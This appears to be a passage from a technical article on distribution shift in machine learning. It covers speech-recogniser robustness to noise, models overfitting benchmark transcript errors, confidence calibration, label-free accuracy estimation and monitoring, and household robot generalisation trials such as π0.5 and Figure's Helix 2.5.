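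Adding echo lowered the score in this experiment, from 45.9 to 44.9 on noisy speech. Patel and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the echo in training and the echo in the test. Saini and colleagues, however, cite earlier work, also by researchers at Treble, in which training on more accurate simulated echo cut the median WER on measured rooms by up to 38% compared with training on a simpler simulation. A developer who adds echo should therefore test the system on recordings from the kind of room where it will be used.

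### Why clean benchmarks hide the differences

In FFASR, the 15 systems had nearly the same WER close up, so a ranking based on clean speech depends on differences of a few tenths of a point. A system can rank first because it is slightly better on easy audio, even if it is much worse on hard audio, as Canary's results in Speech Robust Bench illustrate. The content of the test also matters. In a comparison of only a few models, Likhomanenko and colleagues found that WER on TED talks predicted WER on social media videos well, while WER on LibriSpeech's clean test was among the worst predictors.

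Some systems have also adapted to the benchmarks themselves. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 11 open models using VoxPopuli, a popular dataset of European Parliament speeches. The dataset's official transcripts contain many mistakes, such as often leaving out the "thank you" at the start of a speech. If a recogniser correctly transcribes the missing words, the benchmark counts them as errors.

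To find such mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where four recognisers all disagreed with the official transcript in the same way. In the part of the data that human annotators had checked, they had also marked 93% of these places. The six best-scoring models on VoxPopuli, with WERs of 5.4% to 5.8%, reproduced between 18% and 30% of the mistakes, while models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The mistakes affect about 3% of the words in the transcripts, so reproducing 30% of them instead of 10% would improve a model's WER by roughly 0.6 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two groups.

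In further tests, the models tended to make the same mistakes when a synthetic voice imitating a speaker from the test set read the sentences, but many stopped when a generic voice read the same words. Adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation to the end of a recording also made the mistakes much rarer for five models. The models had apparently learned to use the sound of the benchmark as a cue for how its transcripts are written, which is a shortcut like the one in the stars and moons example.

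It is unclear how the models learned this behaviour. Developers may have chosen among versions of a model by their benchmark scores, or test data may have leaked into training. Speakers who appeared in both the training and test data did not trigger the behaviour more often than others, so the overlap alone does not explain it. The study comes from Hume AI, which has an interest in promoting its own private test. Still, the finding supports keeping the FFASR and RW-Voice-EQ recordings private.

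### How much of the gap remains

With mild noise and echo, the remaining gap is fairly small for the best systems. In FFASR, the best result at high SNR was 6.7%, less than 3 points above the best close-up result. At low SNR, the gap was almost 25 points.

FFASR has neither human listeners nor a model trained on its own conditions, so it is hard to estimate how much of that larger gap better training could remove. But all the systems were tested on the same recordings. At low SNR, the best system had a WER of 28.4% and the average was 41.3%, so about 13 points of the average come from the models rather than from lost information. The models' share could be larger, since a better model might also avoid some of the best system's errors.

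The dinner party recordings provide an old matched baseline for similarly difficult audio. On these recordings, the joint model with added noise had a WER of 51.7% in 2021, while the best single model trained on recordings of such parties had 38.6%. The matched model also used a language model, so training data may not explain the whole 13-point difference. Leading systems had improved to 25.5% by around 2023–24, according to Jurafsky and Martin.

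A small amount of speech from the new setting can close much of the gap. Likhomanenko and colleagues fine-tuned their joint model with added noise on one hour of transcribed social media videos. Its WER on noisy videos fell from 21.5% to 18.8%, slightly better than the 19.1% of the model trained on 5,000 hours of such videos. With ten hours, it beat that model on clean, noisy and extreme videos. This approach is practical for a company that installs a recogniser at one site, but not for a phone or a wearable device, whose acoustic environment may change every hour.

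## Controlled experiments: confidence and accuracy estimates under shift

A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on noisy audio does less harm if its confidence also falls. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that confidence often stays high, and later experiments tested this.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. With $N$ answers and bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

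$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a recogniser transcribes 100 words in quiet and 100 in noise, and its confidences fall into two bins (the figures are invented):

| Setting | Average confidence | Words | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 95% | 80 | 72 | 90% | 5 points |
| Quiet | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
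| Noise | 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 25 points |
| Noise | 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04 in quiet and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.175 in noise. The recogniser's average confidence falls from 88% in quiet to 77.5% in noise, but its accuracy falls much further, from 84% to 60%.

A low ECE does not make confidence useful. If the recogniser gave every word recorded in quiet a confidence of 84%, equal to its accuracy there, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell from the confidence which words to check. ECE also does not measure the direction of the error, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same score.

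### Whisper in increasing noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested the medium-sized English version of Whisper on 400 sentences at 29 noise levels, from +10 to −18 dB. The noise had the average spectrum and rhythm of speech but contained no words. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they recorded the model's confidence and whether the token was right. They called a token overconfident if it was wrong and had a confidence of at least 0.7. They also trained a correction, which gave the "after" figures:

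| SNR | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfident tokens before | Overconfident tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

Whisper's word error rate began to climb quickly below 0 dB, but its calibration stayed fairly stable until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. Between those points, Whisper made more mistakes, and its confidence fell about as much as it should have. From −18 to −5 dB, 11.1% of tokens were overconfident. In the loudest noise, the confidence scores were less informative than giving every token the same average score would have been.

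The 2016 warning is therefore right about severe noise but too strong for moderate noise, at least for this model. The worst conditions were extreme, with noise carrying about 30 times the energy of the speech at −15 dB. However, Huo and colleagues left out transcripts that looked like obvious hallucinations, so their figures do not cover the invented sentences that small Whisper models produced in the FFASR tests.

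### Correcting confidence after training

The correction builds on temperature scaling. A recogniser gives each candidate token $i$ a score $x_i$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

Normally the temperature $T$ is 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the transcript stays the same. If two candidates have scores of 3 and 0, the confidence in the better one is 95% at $T = 1$ and 82% at $T = 2$.

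Huo and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to tokens whose confidence was probably too high. A small network flags these tokens using each token's scores, identity and position, and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. Another network sets a temperature above 1 for each flagged token, which can only lower its confidence.

Between −18 and −5 dB, this correction cut the ECE from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. Choosing one temperature for each noise level lowered the ECE only to 0.082, so it matters which tokens the correction changes. Only about 30% of the tokens the network flagged were overconfident, and it missed about 30% of the overconfident ones.

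The correction also made calibration worse in moderate noise, doubling the ECE between −5 and 0 dB. The researchers had trained it only on speech at −5 dB or below, so moderate noise was a distribution shift for the correction itself. They used only one recogniser and the same kind of artificial noise for training and testing, so it is unclear whether the correction would work with another model or in a real café.

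### Calibration on distorted images

The largest early comparison of calibration methods under shift used mainly images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tested models that predict clicks on advertisements, replacing some of the input categories at random. These are the ECEs for the median case and, for the photographs, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceeded:

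| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling used one temperature for all inputs, fitted on undistorted data. It worked well for mild distortions, but its advantage shrank as the distortions grew stronger, and on the ad data it was worse than no correction. Dropout repeats a prediction many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averages the results. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. These networks tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so the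 average is less confident there. Five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters gave none, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

No method stayed well calibrated as the shift grew. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of letters, for which no answer could be right. Most methods still produced very confident answers. These networks were small by today's standards, and running five or ten copies of a large modern model takes a lot of computing power.

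### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Miscalibrated confidence can still help a developer estimate a model's accuracy at a new site without labels. The simplest estimate is the average confidence there. In the worked example it is 77.5% in noise, far above the true accuracy of 60%. In 2021, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using the difference of confidences instead:

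1. Measure accuracy and average confidence on labelled data from the old setting (84% and 88% in the example).
2. Measure average confidence on unlabelled data from the new setting (77.5%).
3. Subtract the fall in confidence from the old accuracy: 84 − (88 − 77.5) = 73.5%.

This estimate is exact if the model is overconfident by the same amount in both settings. In the example, overconfidence grows from 4 to 17.5 points, so the estimate is still 13.5 points too high. A refined version first measures, on artificially distorted images, how much accuracy usually changes when confidence changes by one point.

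Guillory and colleagues tested the method with 12 ImageNet networks on sketches, video frames and other images that differed from the training photographs. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an average error of 23 percentage points, compared with 9 for average confidence, 7 for the simple difference of confidences and 5 for the refined version. But on photographs that other researchers had selected because a classifier got them wrong, even the refined version was off by 39 points. It also did worse than average confidence for two kinds of blur, and for one network trained on heavily altered images. That network had learned to cope with artificial distortions, so its confidence on them was probably a poor guide to how its confidence would change on other images.

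Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count doubtful answers instead of averaging confidences. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. On labelled data from the old setting, find the threshold for which the share of answers below it equals the error rate.
2. In the new setting, use the share of answers below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

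In the example, the error rate in quiet is 16%. If 16 of the 100 quiet words have a confidence below 70%, the threshold is 70%. If 38 of the 100 noisy words fall below it, the estimated accuracy in noise is 62%, close to the true 60%. The words below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, as long as their number continues to match the number of errors.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods with one that uses disagreement. It trains a second network on the same data from a different random start and takes the rate at which the two disagree as the error rate. The table gives the average error of each accuracy estimate in percentage points, after temperature scaling on data from the old setting:

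| Test | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial distortions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
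| 26 classes of objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but all the methods did badly when a familiar class contained new kinds of examples, such as an unfamiliar breed of dog. An error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most safety decisions.

A small mathematical model helps explain when the threshold works. It has one feature that always identifies the right answer and one shortcut. Garg and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier that uses both, the estimate stays correct no matter how reliable the shortcut is in the new setting. But if the values of the reliable feature cover a narrower range than before, the estimate can be too high.

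### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, which is probably why disagreement did so badly on the Amazon reviews. The three-classifier method described earlier has the same weakness. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports a pattern that partly avoids it. Across many neural networks and datasets, the agreement between pairs of networks in a new setting was often a linear function of their agreement in the old one. When it was, the networks' accuracy in the two settings followed nearly the same line.

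A developer can use this as follows:

1. Take several networks and measure how often each pair agrees, in the old setting and in the new one.
2. Plot the new rates against the old ones and check whether the points lie close to a line.
3. If they do, use the line to convert each network's known accuracy in the old setting into an estimate for the new one.

Suppose pairs of networks that agree on 90% of old examples agree on 78% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of old examples agree on 66% of new ones. Agreement on new examples then falls 1.2 points for each point it falls on old ones. If accuracy follows the same line, a network that is 85% accurate on old examples should be about 72% accurate on new ones. The method allows for some shared mistakes between networks because it uses the change in agreement rather than its level.

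The check in the second step needs no labels, which is an advantage over the other methods. If the points do not lie on a line, the developer knows not to use the estimate. But the regularity has been observed in neural networks, not proven, and *Agreement-on-the-Line* does not present it as universal. The method also requires several networks, which a company that has bought a single recogniser may not have.

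### Why no estimator always works

Garg and colleagues proved that labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one are enough to determine a model's accuracy in the new setting only if further assumptions determine how inputs relate to outputs there. For example, suppose a spoken-command recogniser can distinguish two kinds of sound and answers "stop" to one and "play" to the other. It recognises every "stop" command but mistakes 40% of "play" commands for "stop". At home people say both equally often, so it answers "stop" 70% of the time and is wrong 20% of the time.

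At a new site, the recogniser answers "stop" 85% of the time, and two explanations fit the recordings. If the only change is that people say "play" less often, this is label shift: "play" makes up 25% of commands, and the error rate falls to 10%. If the probability of each command given the sound is the same as before, it is covariate shift. The recogniser is then wrong on 2/7 of the sounds it takes for "stop", as it was at the original site, and the error rate rises to 0.85 × 2/7, or about 24%.

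All of these estimators fail under concept shift. For the client who wants British spelling, the recogniser's confidence and its agreement with other recognisers don't change, so every estimate stays the same while the number of errors rises.

### A detected shift need not be harmful

A more common kind of monitoring compares only the inputs and raises an alarm when they change. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested whether such alarms identify a loss of accuracy. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts, to find tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. Three hospitals with the same scanner served as the reference, and the other two each had a different scanner.

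By two measures of distance, the images from both new hospitals differed from the reference about 25 times as much as random samples of the reference did. By a third measure, they differed about 130 times as much for one hospital and 270 times for the other. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one, fell by about 0.25 at the hospital with the smaller difference and rose slightly at the other.

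The model's confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. Guan and Zhou measured how far its tumour probabilities were from 50% on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This distance fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where accuracy dropped and rose by about 0.1 at the other. The pattern held in all 20 batches of images from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner and stain, so the evidence amounts to two hospitals. This measure also would not detect a drop in accuracy if the model stayed confident.

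Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, compared alarms over a wider range of conditions, all simulated. Their network estimates how a radio channel distorts a signal, using pilots, which are signals the receiver knows in advance. Their monitor hides some of the pilots from the network and checks how well it reconstructs them. The researchers set every alarm to go off in 5% of cases under reference conditions, then counted how often it went off when the network's error had grown by at least half (harmful shifts) or by at most a fifth (benign shifts):

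| What the alarm monitors | Alarms under harmful shifts | Alarms under benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 38% | 31% |
| Activity inside the network | 58% | 34% |
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |

The input alarm hardly distinguished harmful shifts from benign ones. Averaging over five time windows improved the pilot monitor, which then flagged 96% of harmful shifts and 8% of benign ones, but it also made the other two alarms flag more benign shifts, raising their rates above 50%. The pilots provide labels without annotation, and most systems have no equivalent. A speech recogniser, for example, would need something like a phrase whose wording is known in advance.

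Even a monitor that measures error well can make a system perform worse if it measures the wrong kind of error. In one test, Darabi and colleagues used their monitor to switch between the network and a conventional method, choosing whichever had the smaller error. The average error fell, but the receiver failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, compared with 16–17% for the conventional method alone. The network's errors were smaller, but they were of a type that interfered more with decoding.

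### Changed users or broken data

An input alarm also does not identify what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops one week, subscribers may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. The drop may also come from a database fault that replaced some people's activity with zeros, while their behaviour stayed the same.

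Importance weighting works in only one of these cases. Leest and colleagues used it to estimate the model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. When behaviour really changed, the estimate was off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. When the database was at fault, weighting did worse than assuming no change (off by 0.16 rather than 0.09) because it treated active subscribers with false zeros as if they were inactive.

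Their alternative is to recreate the present conditions in old data that already have labels:

1. Use the system's own records, such as counts of failed database lookups, to find out which parts of the data processing have changed.
2. Introduce the same faults into the old data.
3. Weight the old examples to match the current users, using only variables the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its answers with the known labels.

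Rerunning the test with one fault removed estimates how much repairing it would help. On the music data with missing values, the method's accuracy estimates were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. But for the F1 of a model that predicts loan defaults, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than this method.

In a 12-week demonstration with five faults, one failed lookup affected many subscribers in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little, and a wrong table of payment methods mattered more. The test missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. The researchers created the faults themselves, and in the main experiments the method had complete information about which ones were present. The method also depends on tabular data with a recorded history, so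 applying it to images or audio would need further work.

### Withholding doubtful answers

Instead of estimating its overall accuracy, a system can abstain, which means withholding the answers whose confidence is below a threshold. A higher threshold avoids more errors but also withholds more correct answers. Suppose the developer of the recogniser in the worked example uses clean data to choose a threshold of 80%:

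| Setting | Words withheld | Errors avoided | Correct words lost | Error rate before | Error rate of the remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 20 of 100 | 8 | 12 | 16% | 10% |
| Noise | 50 of 100 | 25 | 25 | 40% | 30% |

In noise, the recogniser withholds more than twice as many words as in quiet, and the words it keeps are still wrong three times as often. The threshold helps in both settings, but the 10% error rate measured on clean data does not hold in noise.

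Whisper behaved similarly. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, wrong tokens that passed made up about 5% of all tokens at 0 dB and above, and 22.4% between −18 and −15 dB. The error rate among the tokens that passed must have been at least as high.

Even in mild noise, its confidence only modestly separated correct tokens from wrong ones. Huo and colleagues found that a threshold that let through only 25% of the wrong tokens also withheld about 25% of the correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, such a threshold removes 75 errors but also 225 correct tokens, and the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 3.6%. Between −18 and −5 dB, the corresponding figure was 28.8%, and their correction lowered it only to 27.8%. The correction therefore makes a fixed threshold safer mainly by causing more tokens to fall below it, including correct ones, and hardly improves the trade-off between removing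 errors and keeping correct tokens.

Inputs of a kind absent from training are a harder test. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten groups of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other groups, so any answer the classifiers gave for those was wrong. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 90% or more were right. This figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar sequences, which developers seldom know in advance. To promise a maximum error rate, a developer therefore has to check the confidence threshold on labelled examples from the setting where the system will run.

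## Field trials: robots in rooms they were not trained in

To learn how well a robot works in unfamiliar rooms, researchers have to take it to some and count how often it succeeds. They can test many speech recognisers on the same recordings because a recogniser's output doesn't affect what it hears next, but a robot's actions change what its cameras see next.

### What changes outside the laboratory

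A factory owner can arrange the building around a robot, with constant lighting, parts in fixed positions and a fence to keep people out. In a home, the daylight changes by the hour, and every kitchen has different handles, worktops and crockery. Residents buy new pans and move the chairs, and people and pets walk about while the robot works. Most of this is covariate shift, because the right way to grasp a mug depends on the mug, not the kitchen. Some of it is concept shift, because one family keeps scissors in the drawer where another keeps tea towels.

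Rivière and Denain (2026) interviewed roboticists for *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research organisation Epoch AI, and estimated that the picking robots companies use in warehouses are over 99% reliable. Of six household tasks they examined, only folding laundry and tidying a bedroom had worked in new homes with new objects. Robots that only move around do better in unfamiliar places than robots that handle things, because a 10 cm error rarely matters when crossing a room but makes a robot miss a glass it is trying to grasp.

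### Compounding errors

Most of the robots in these trials learn by imitation. People perform a task many times, and a model, called a policy, learns to predict their next action from camera images. The training data therefore show the situations that a competent person gets into. If the robot grips a mug off centre, the mug tilts, and few demonstrations contain a tilted mug. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the robot further from the situations in the demonstrations. This shift can occur even in the room where the demonstrations took place.

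Suppose a task takes $T$ actions and the policy gets a fraction $\epsilon$ of them wrong in situations like those in the demonstrations. If it always recovers at once, it makes $\epsilon T$ wrong actions on average. If it never recovers, every action from the first mistake onwards is wrong, and the average is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

when $\epsilon T$ is small. For a five-minute task with one action per second and an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 41 wrong actions instead of 0.3. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that growth with the square of $T$ is the worst case for imitation.

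An unfamiliar room also raises $\epsilon$, the chance of a mistake on each action. When $\epsilon$ is 0.1%, the robot completes all 300 actions without a mistake 74% of the time, but when $\epsilon$ is 1%, it does so only 5% of the time. A modest loss of accuracy on single images can therefore ruin a long task unless the robot can recover from mistakes.

One remedy is to train on the situations the robot's own mistakes produce. In a method Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the learner acts, an expert labels the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and those labels are added to the training data. An easier method is to start each demonstration from a different position, so the data include more ways of approaching an object.

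### Random simulations and data from real homes

Simulation can provide far more variety than a laboratory. In domain randomisation, developers randomly vary the simulated textures, lighting and camera positions, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network entirely on unrealistic simulated images with random textures to locate objects on a table. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter.

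The technique is still in use. The robotics company Figure says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained the network controlling its humanoid robot's balance and movement in more than 200,000 randomised simulated environments. But randomisation only varies what the simulator includes, so a robot trained in a simulator without cats will not encounter one there, however much the lights and textures change.

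In 2018, Gupta and colleagues instead collected varied data from real homes, using robots costing less than $3,000 each to record about 28,000 attempts at grasping objects. They reported a 43.7% improvement over a model trained on laboratory data when they tested in homes that were not in the training data. The experiment showed that where the data came from mattered, but it did not establish how many homes a developer would need.

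### How many rooms are enough?

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which are easy to carry from room to room, and tested the resulting policies on a real robot arm more than 15,000 times. For their main experiment they used up to 32 environments, each with its own object. They tested every policy in eight new environments with new objects. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task, without knowing which policy was running, and the score is the share of possible points:

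| Training environments, each with one object | Pouring from a bottle | Placing a computer mouse on its pad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Lin and colleagues describe the improvement as a power law. If $N$ is the number of environment–object pairs, fitting such a law to the mouse scores gives

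$$1 - \text{score} \approx 1.26\,N^{-0.68}$$

so each doubling of $N$ removes about 38% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. By this law a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, a prediction that Lin and colleagues left for others to test.

The extrapolation is risky. The law is based on six points, and the largest has 32 pairs. The fit is also imperfect at both ends. At $N = 1$, the formula gives an impossible gap of 1.26, and from 16 to 32 pairs the real gap shrank by more than half. The formula also assumes that the gap eventually disappears, but more rooms will not close it if some objects are too slippery for the gripper.

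There is stronger evidence that extra demonstrations in the same settings help little. With about 900 demonstrations of the mouse task in total, the score was 0.56 when they came from 8 environment-object pairs, 0.84 from 16 and 0.87 from 32. In a larger dataset, with 16 environments and four objects in each, the score was 0.66 with 800 demonstrations and 0.63 with 6,400. With 16 environments, using several objects in each was hardly better than using one. Lin and colleagues recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations per pair for tasks of this difficulty, then moving to another room.

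The researchers tested the recipe on two new tasks, using data that four people collected in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 87.5% of trials at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers, again in eight new environments. Success rates varied somewhat between rooms. The pouring policy succeeded in 85% of trials overall but only 40% in one of the eight environments, although that figure comes from five attempts.

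Their collection method also left out some conditions that a household robot would meet. The gripper tracked its position by camera, which fails in dark areas and in front of blank walls, so demonstrations from such places tended to drop out. Doors and drawers can block the camera's view, so the researchers avoided tasks that involved them. They also advise keeping other moving things out of view, which excludes people and pets. Data from 32 varied rooms can therefore have the same gaps in every room. Collecting more data of this kind has since become practical. For *RDT2*, a 2026 paper on a general-purpose robot model, researchers recorded more than 10,000 hours with a hand-held device.

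### π0.5: one model in unseen homes

The policies in that study each learned a single task. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence trained one model to clean kitchens and bedrooms. The model, also called π0.5, succeeds π0, which earlier tests had shown to use camera viewpoint as a shortcut. Both are vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. π0.5 first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the arm and wheel movements to carry it out.

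To measure the effect of variety, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. More locations would normally also mean more data, so they adjusted the amount of training so that every version saw the same number of different samples. They tested each version in mock homes that were not in the training data, where the robot had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations.

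The researchers also trained a control version on data from the test homes. It did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, so training on the test homes brought little further advantage, though 10 trials per task are too few to detect small differences.

That result depended on a large amount of other data. The mobile robots' household data came to about 400 hours, and 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from elsewhere. Black and colleagues also trained one version only on the mobile robots' data from the 104 locations, and another only on data from the test homes. Both did much worse, so even data from the test homes was no substitute for the broader training. Some apparent failures to handle a new room are therefore due to a more general lack of skill, which would also show up in the original room.

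### What the other data contributed

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives figures for versions trained without one of the sources. The robot had to move a named object into place. The test used new examples of familiar categories and objects from categories that were absent from the robot data:

| Training data | Success, familiar categories | Success, new categories | Chose the right object, new categories |
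|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| Without other robots' laboratory data | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Without stationary arms in homes | 57% | 31% | 33% |

The web data consisted of images with captions, questions and answers, and object positions. This data raised success on new categories by 20 points but made no difference for familiar ones. This may be because the images taught the model what the words referred to. The data made no significant difference to the full cleaning tasks, where the objects were more ordinary.

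Data from other robots mattered in every test. Stationary arms are lighter and easier to move than a mobile robot, so Physical Intelligence could record them in more homes. Without those recordings, the robot chose the right object in only 33% of cases and succeeded in 31%, so most of its failures came from choosing the wrong object. Removing a source also reduces the total amount of data, so these tests do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. The full model did better on new categories, probably only because those objects were easier to handle.

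Lin and colleagues also found that performance depended on broad pretraining. Their pouring policy scored 0.90 with a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images, and 0.03 with the same network trained from scratch.

π0.5 was also trained on examples in which people guided the robot through chores by choosing its next step in words while the model carried out the movements. These examples therefore included situations that the robot's own movements led to, as in the 2011 method for compounding errors. They made up only about 11% of the step-by-step training data for mobile robots, but performance fell significantly without them.

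Black and colleagues tested the complete model in three real homes, where it performed similarly to how it had in the mock homes. The robot could work for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, lost sight of a spill when its arm blocked the view, and sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away.

### Helix 2.5: thirty rented homes

Figure carried out a larger trial in 2026, which it wrote up as *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and run its humanoid robot in them without any new training. The robot, controlled by a model named Helix 2.5, had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿)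 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

According to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from Tencent's technology desk, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room trial, and the trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure gave no credit for partial success, whereas Black and colleagues gave about half the points for half the dishes, so the two sets of results are not comparable. A robot that handles each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time would average 96% if scored by toy, but would pass 56% of trials under Figure's rule.

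Figure had trained the robot on the same three tasks elsewhere, and checked that the toys, towels and bedding in the trial had not appeared in that training. So the trial tested whether the robot's existing skills work in new homes with new objects, not whether it can learn a chore it has never practised.

The company also tested a version without its main source of data, called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app through which people in more than 100 countries had uploaded over 16 million videos for robot training. The version without Index had the same architecture and the same data on the three tasks, but its success rate was 9%. It had no pretraining of any kind, and Lin and colleagues' vision network also failed almost completely when it started from random parameters. The difference between 9% and 56% therefore shows that broad pretraining matters, but not that videos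 of people are better for this than web images or other robots' data.

A comparison with the previous model, Helix 02, bears more directly on matched training, because Figure trained Helix 02 with data from the place where it was tested. According to ifanr, Helix 2.5 reached the same success rate across the 30 unfamiliar homes with half as much task data. The models differ in other ways, so the gain cannot all be credited to the videos.

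If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 percentage points either way. But each home had 14 trials on average, and trials in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 420 trials would carry as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the margin would be about 7 points. All the homes were also in one region. Some competitors reject the company's interpretation and say the model does not generalise at all, as the Chinese outlet GeekPark reported in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). The controlled difference between 56% and 9% is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that view, but no outside group has repeated the trial.

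### Rare harmful acts

A success rate gives all failures the same weight, so leaving one toy on the floor counts the same as knocking over a lamp. Some tests also remove the opportunity for harm. Lin and colleagues tested pouring with the cap on the bottle, so the robot could not spill anything. None of Figure's three tasks involved cleaning chemicals, so even a perfect score would not show whether the robot might use a harsh cleaner on the wrong surface.

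Rare harms also require many more trials than success rates do. Let $h$ be the probability that a trial includes a harmful act. The probability of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-h)^n$. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of $h$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$h = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

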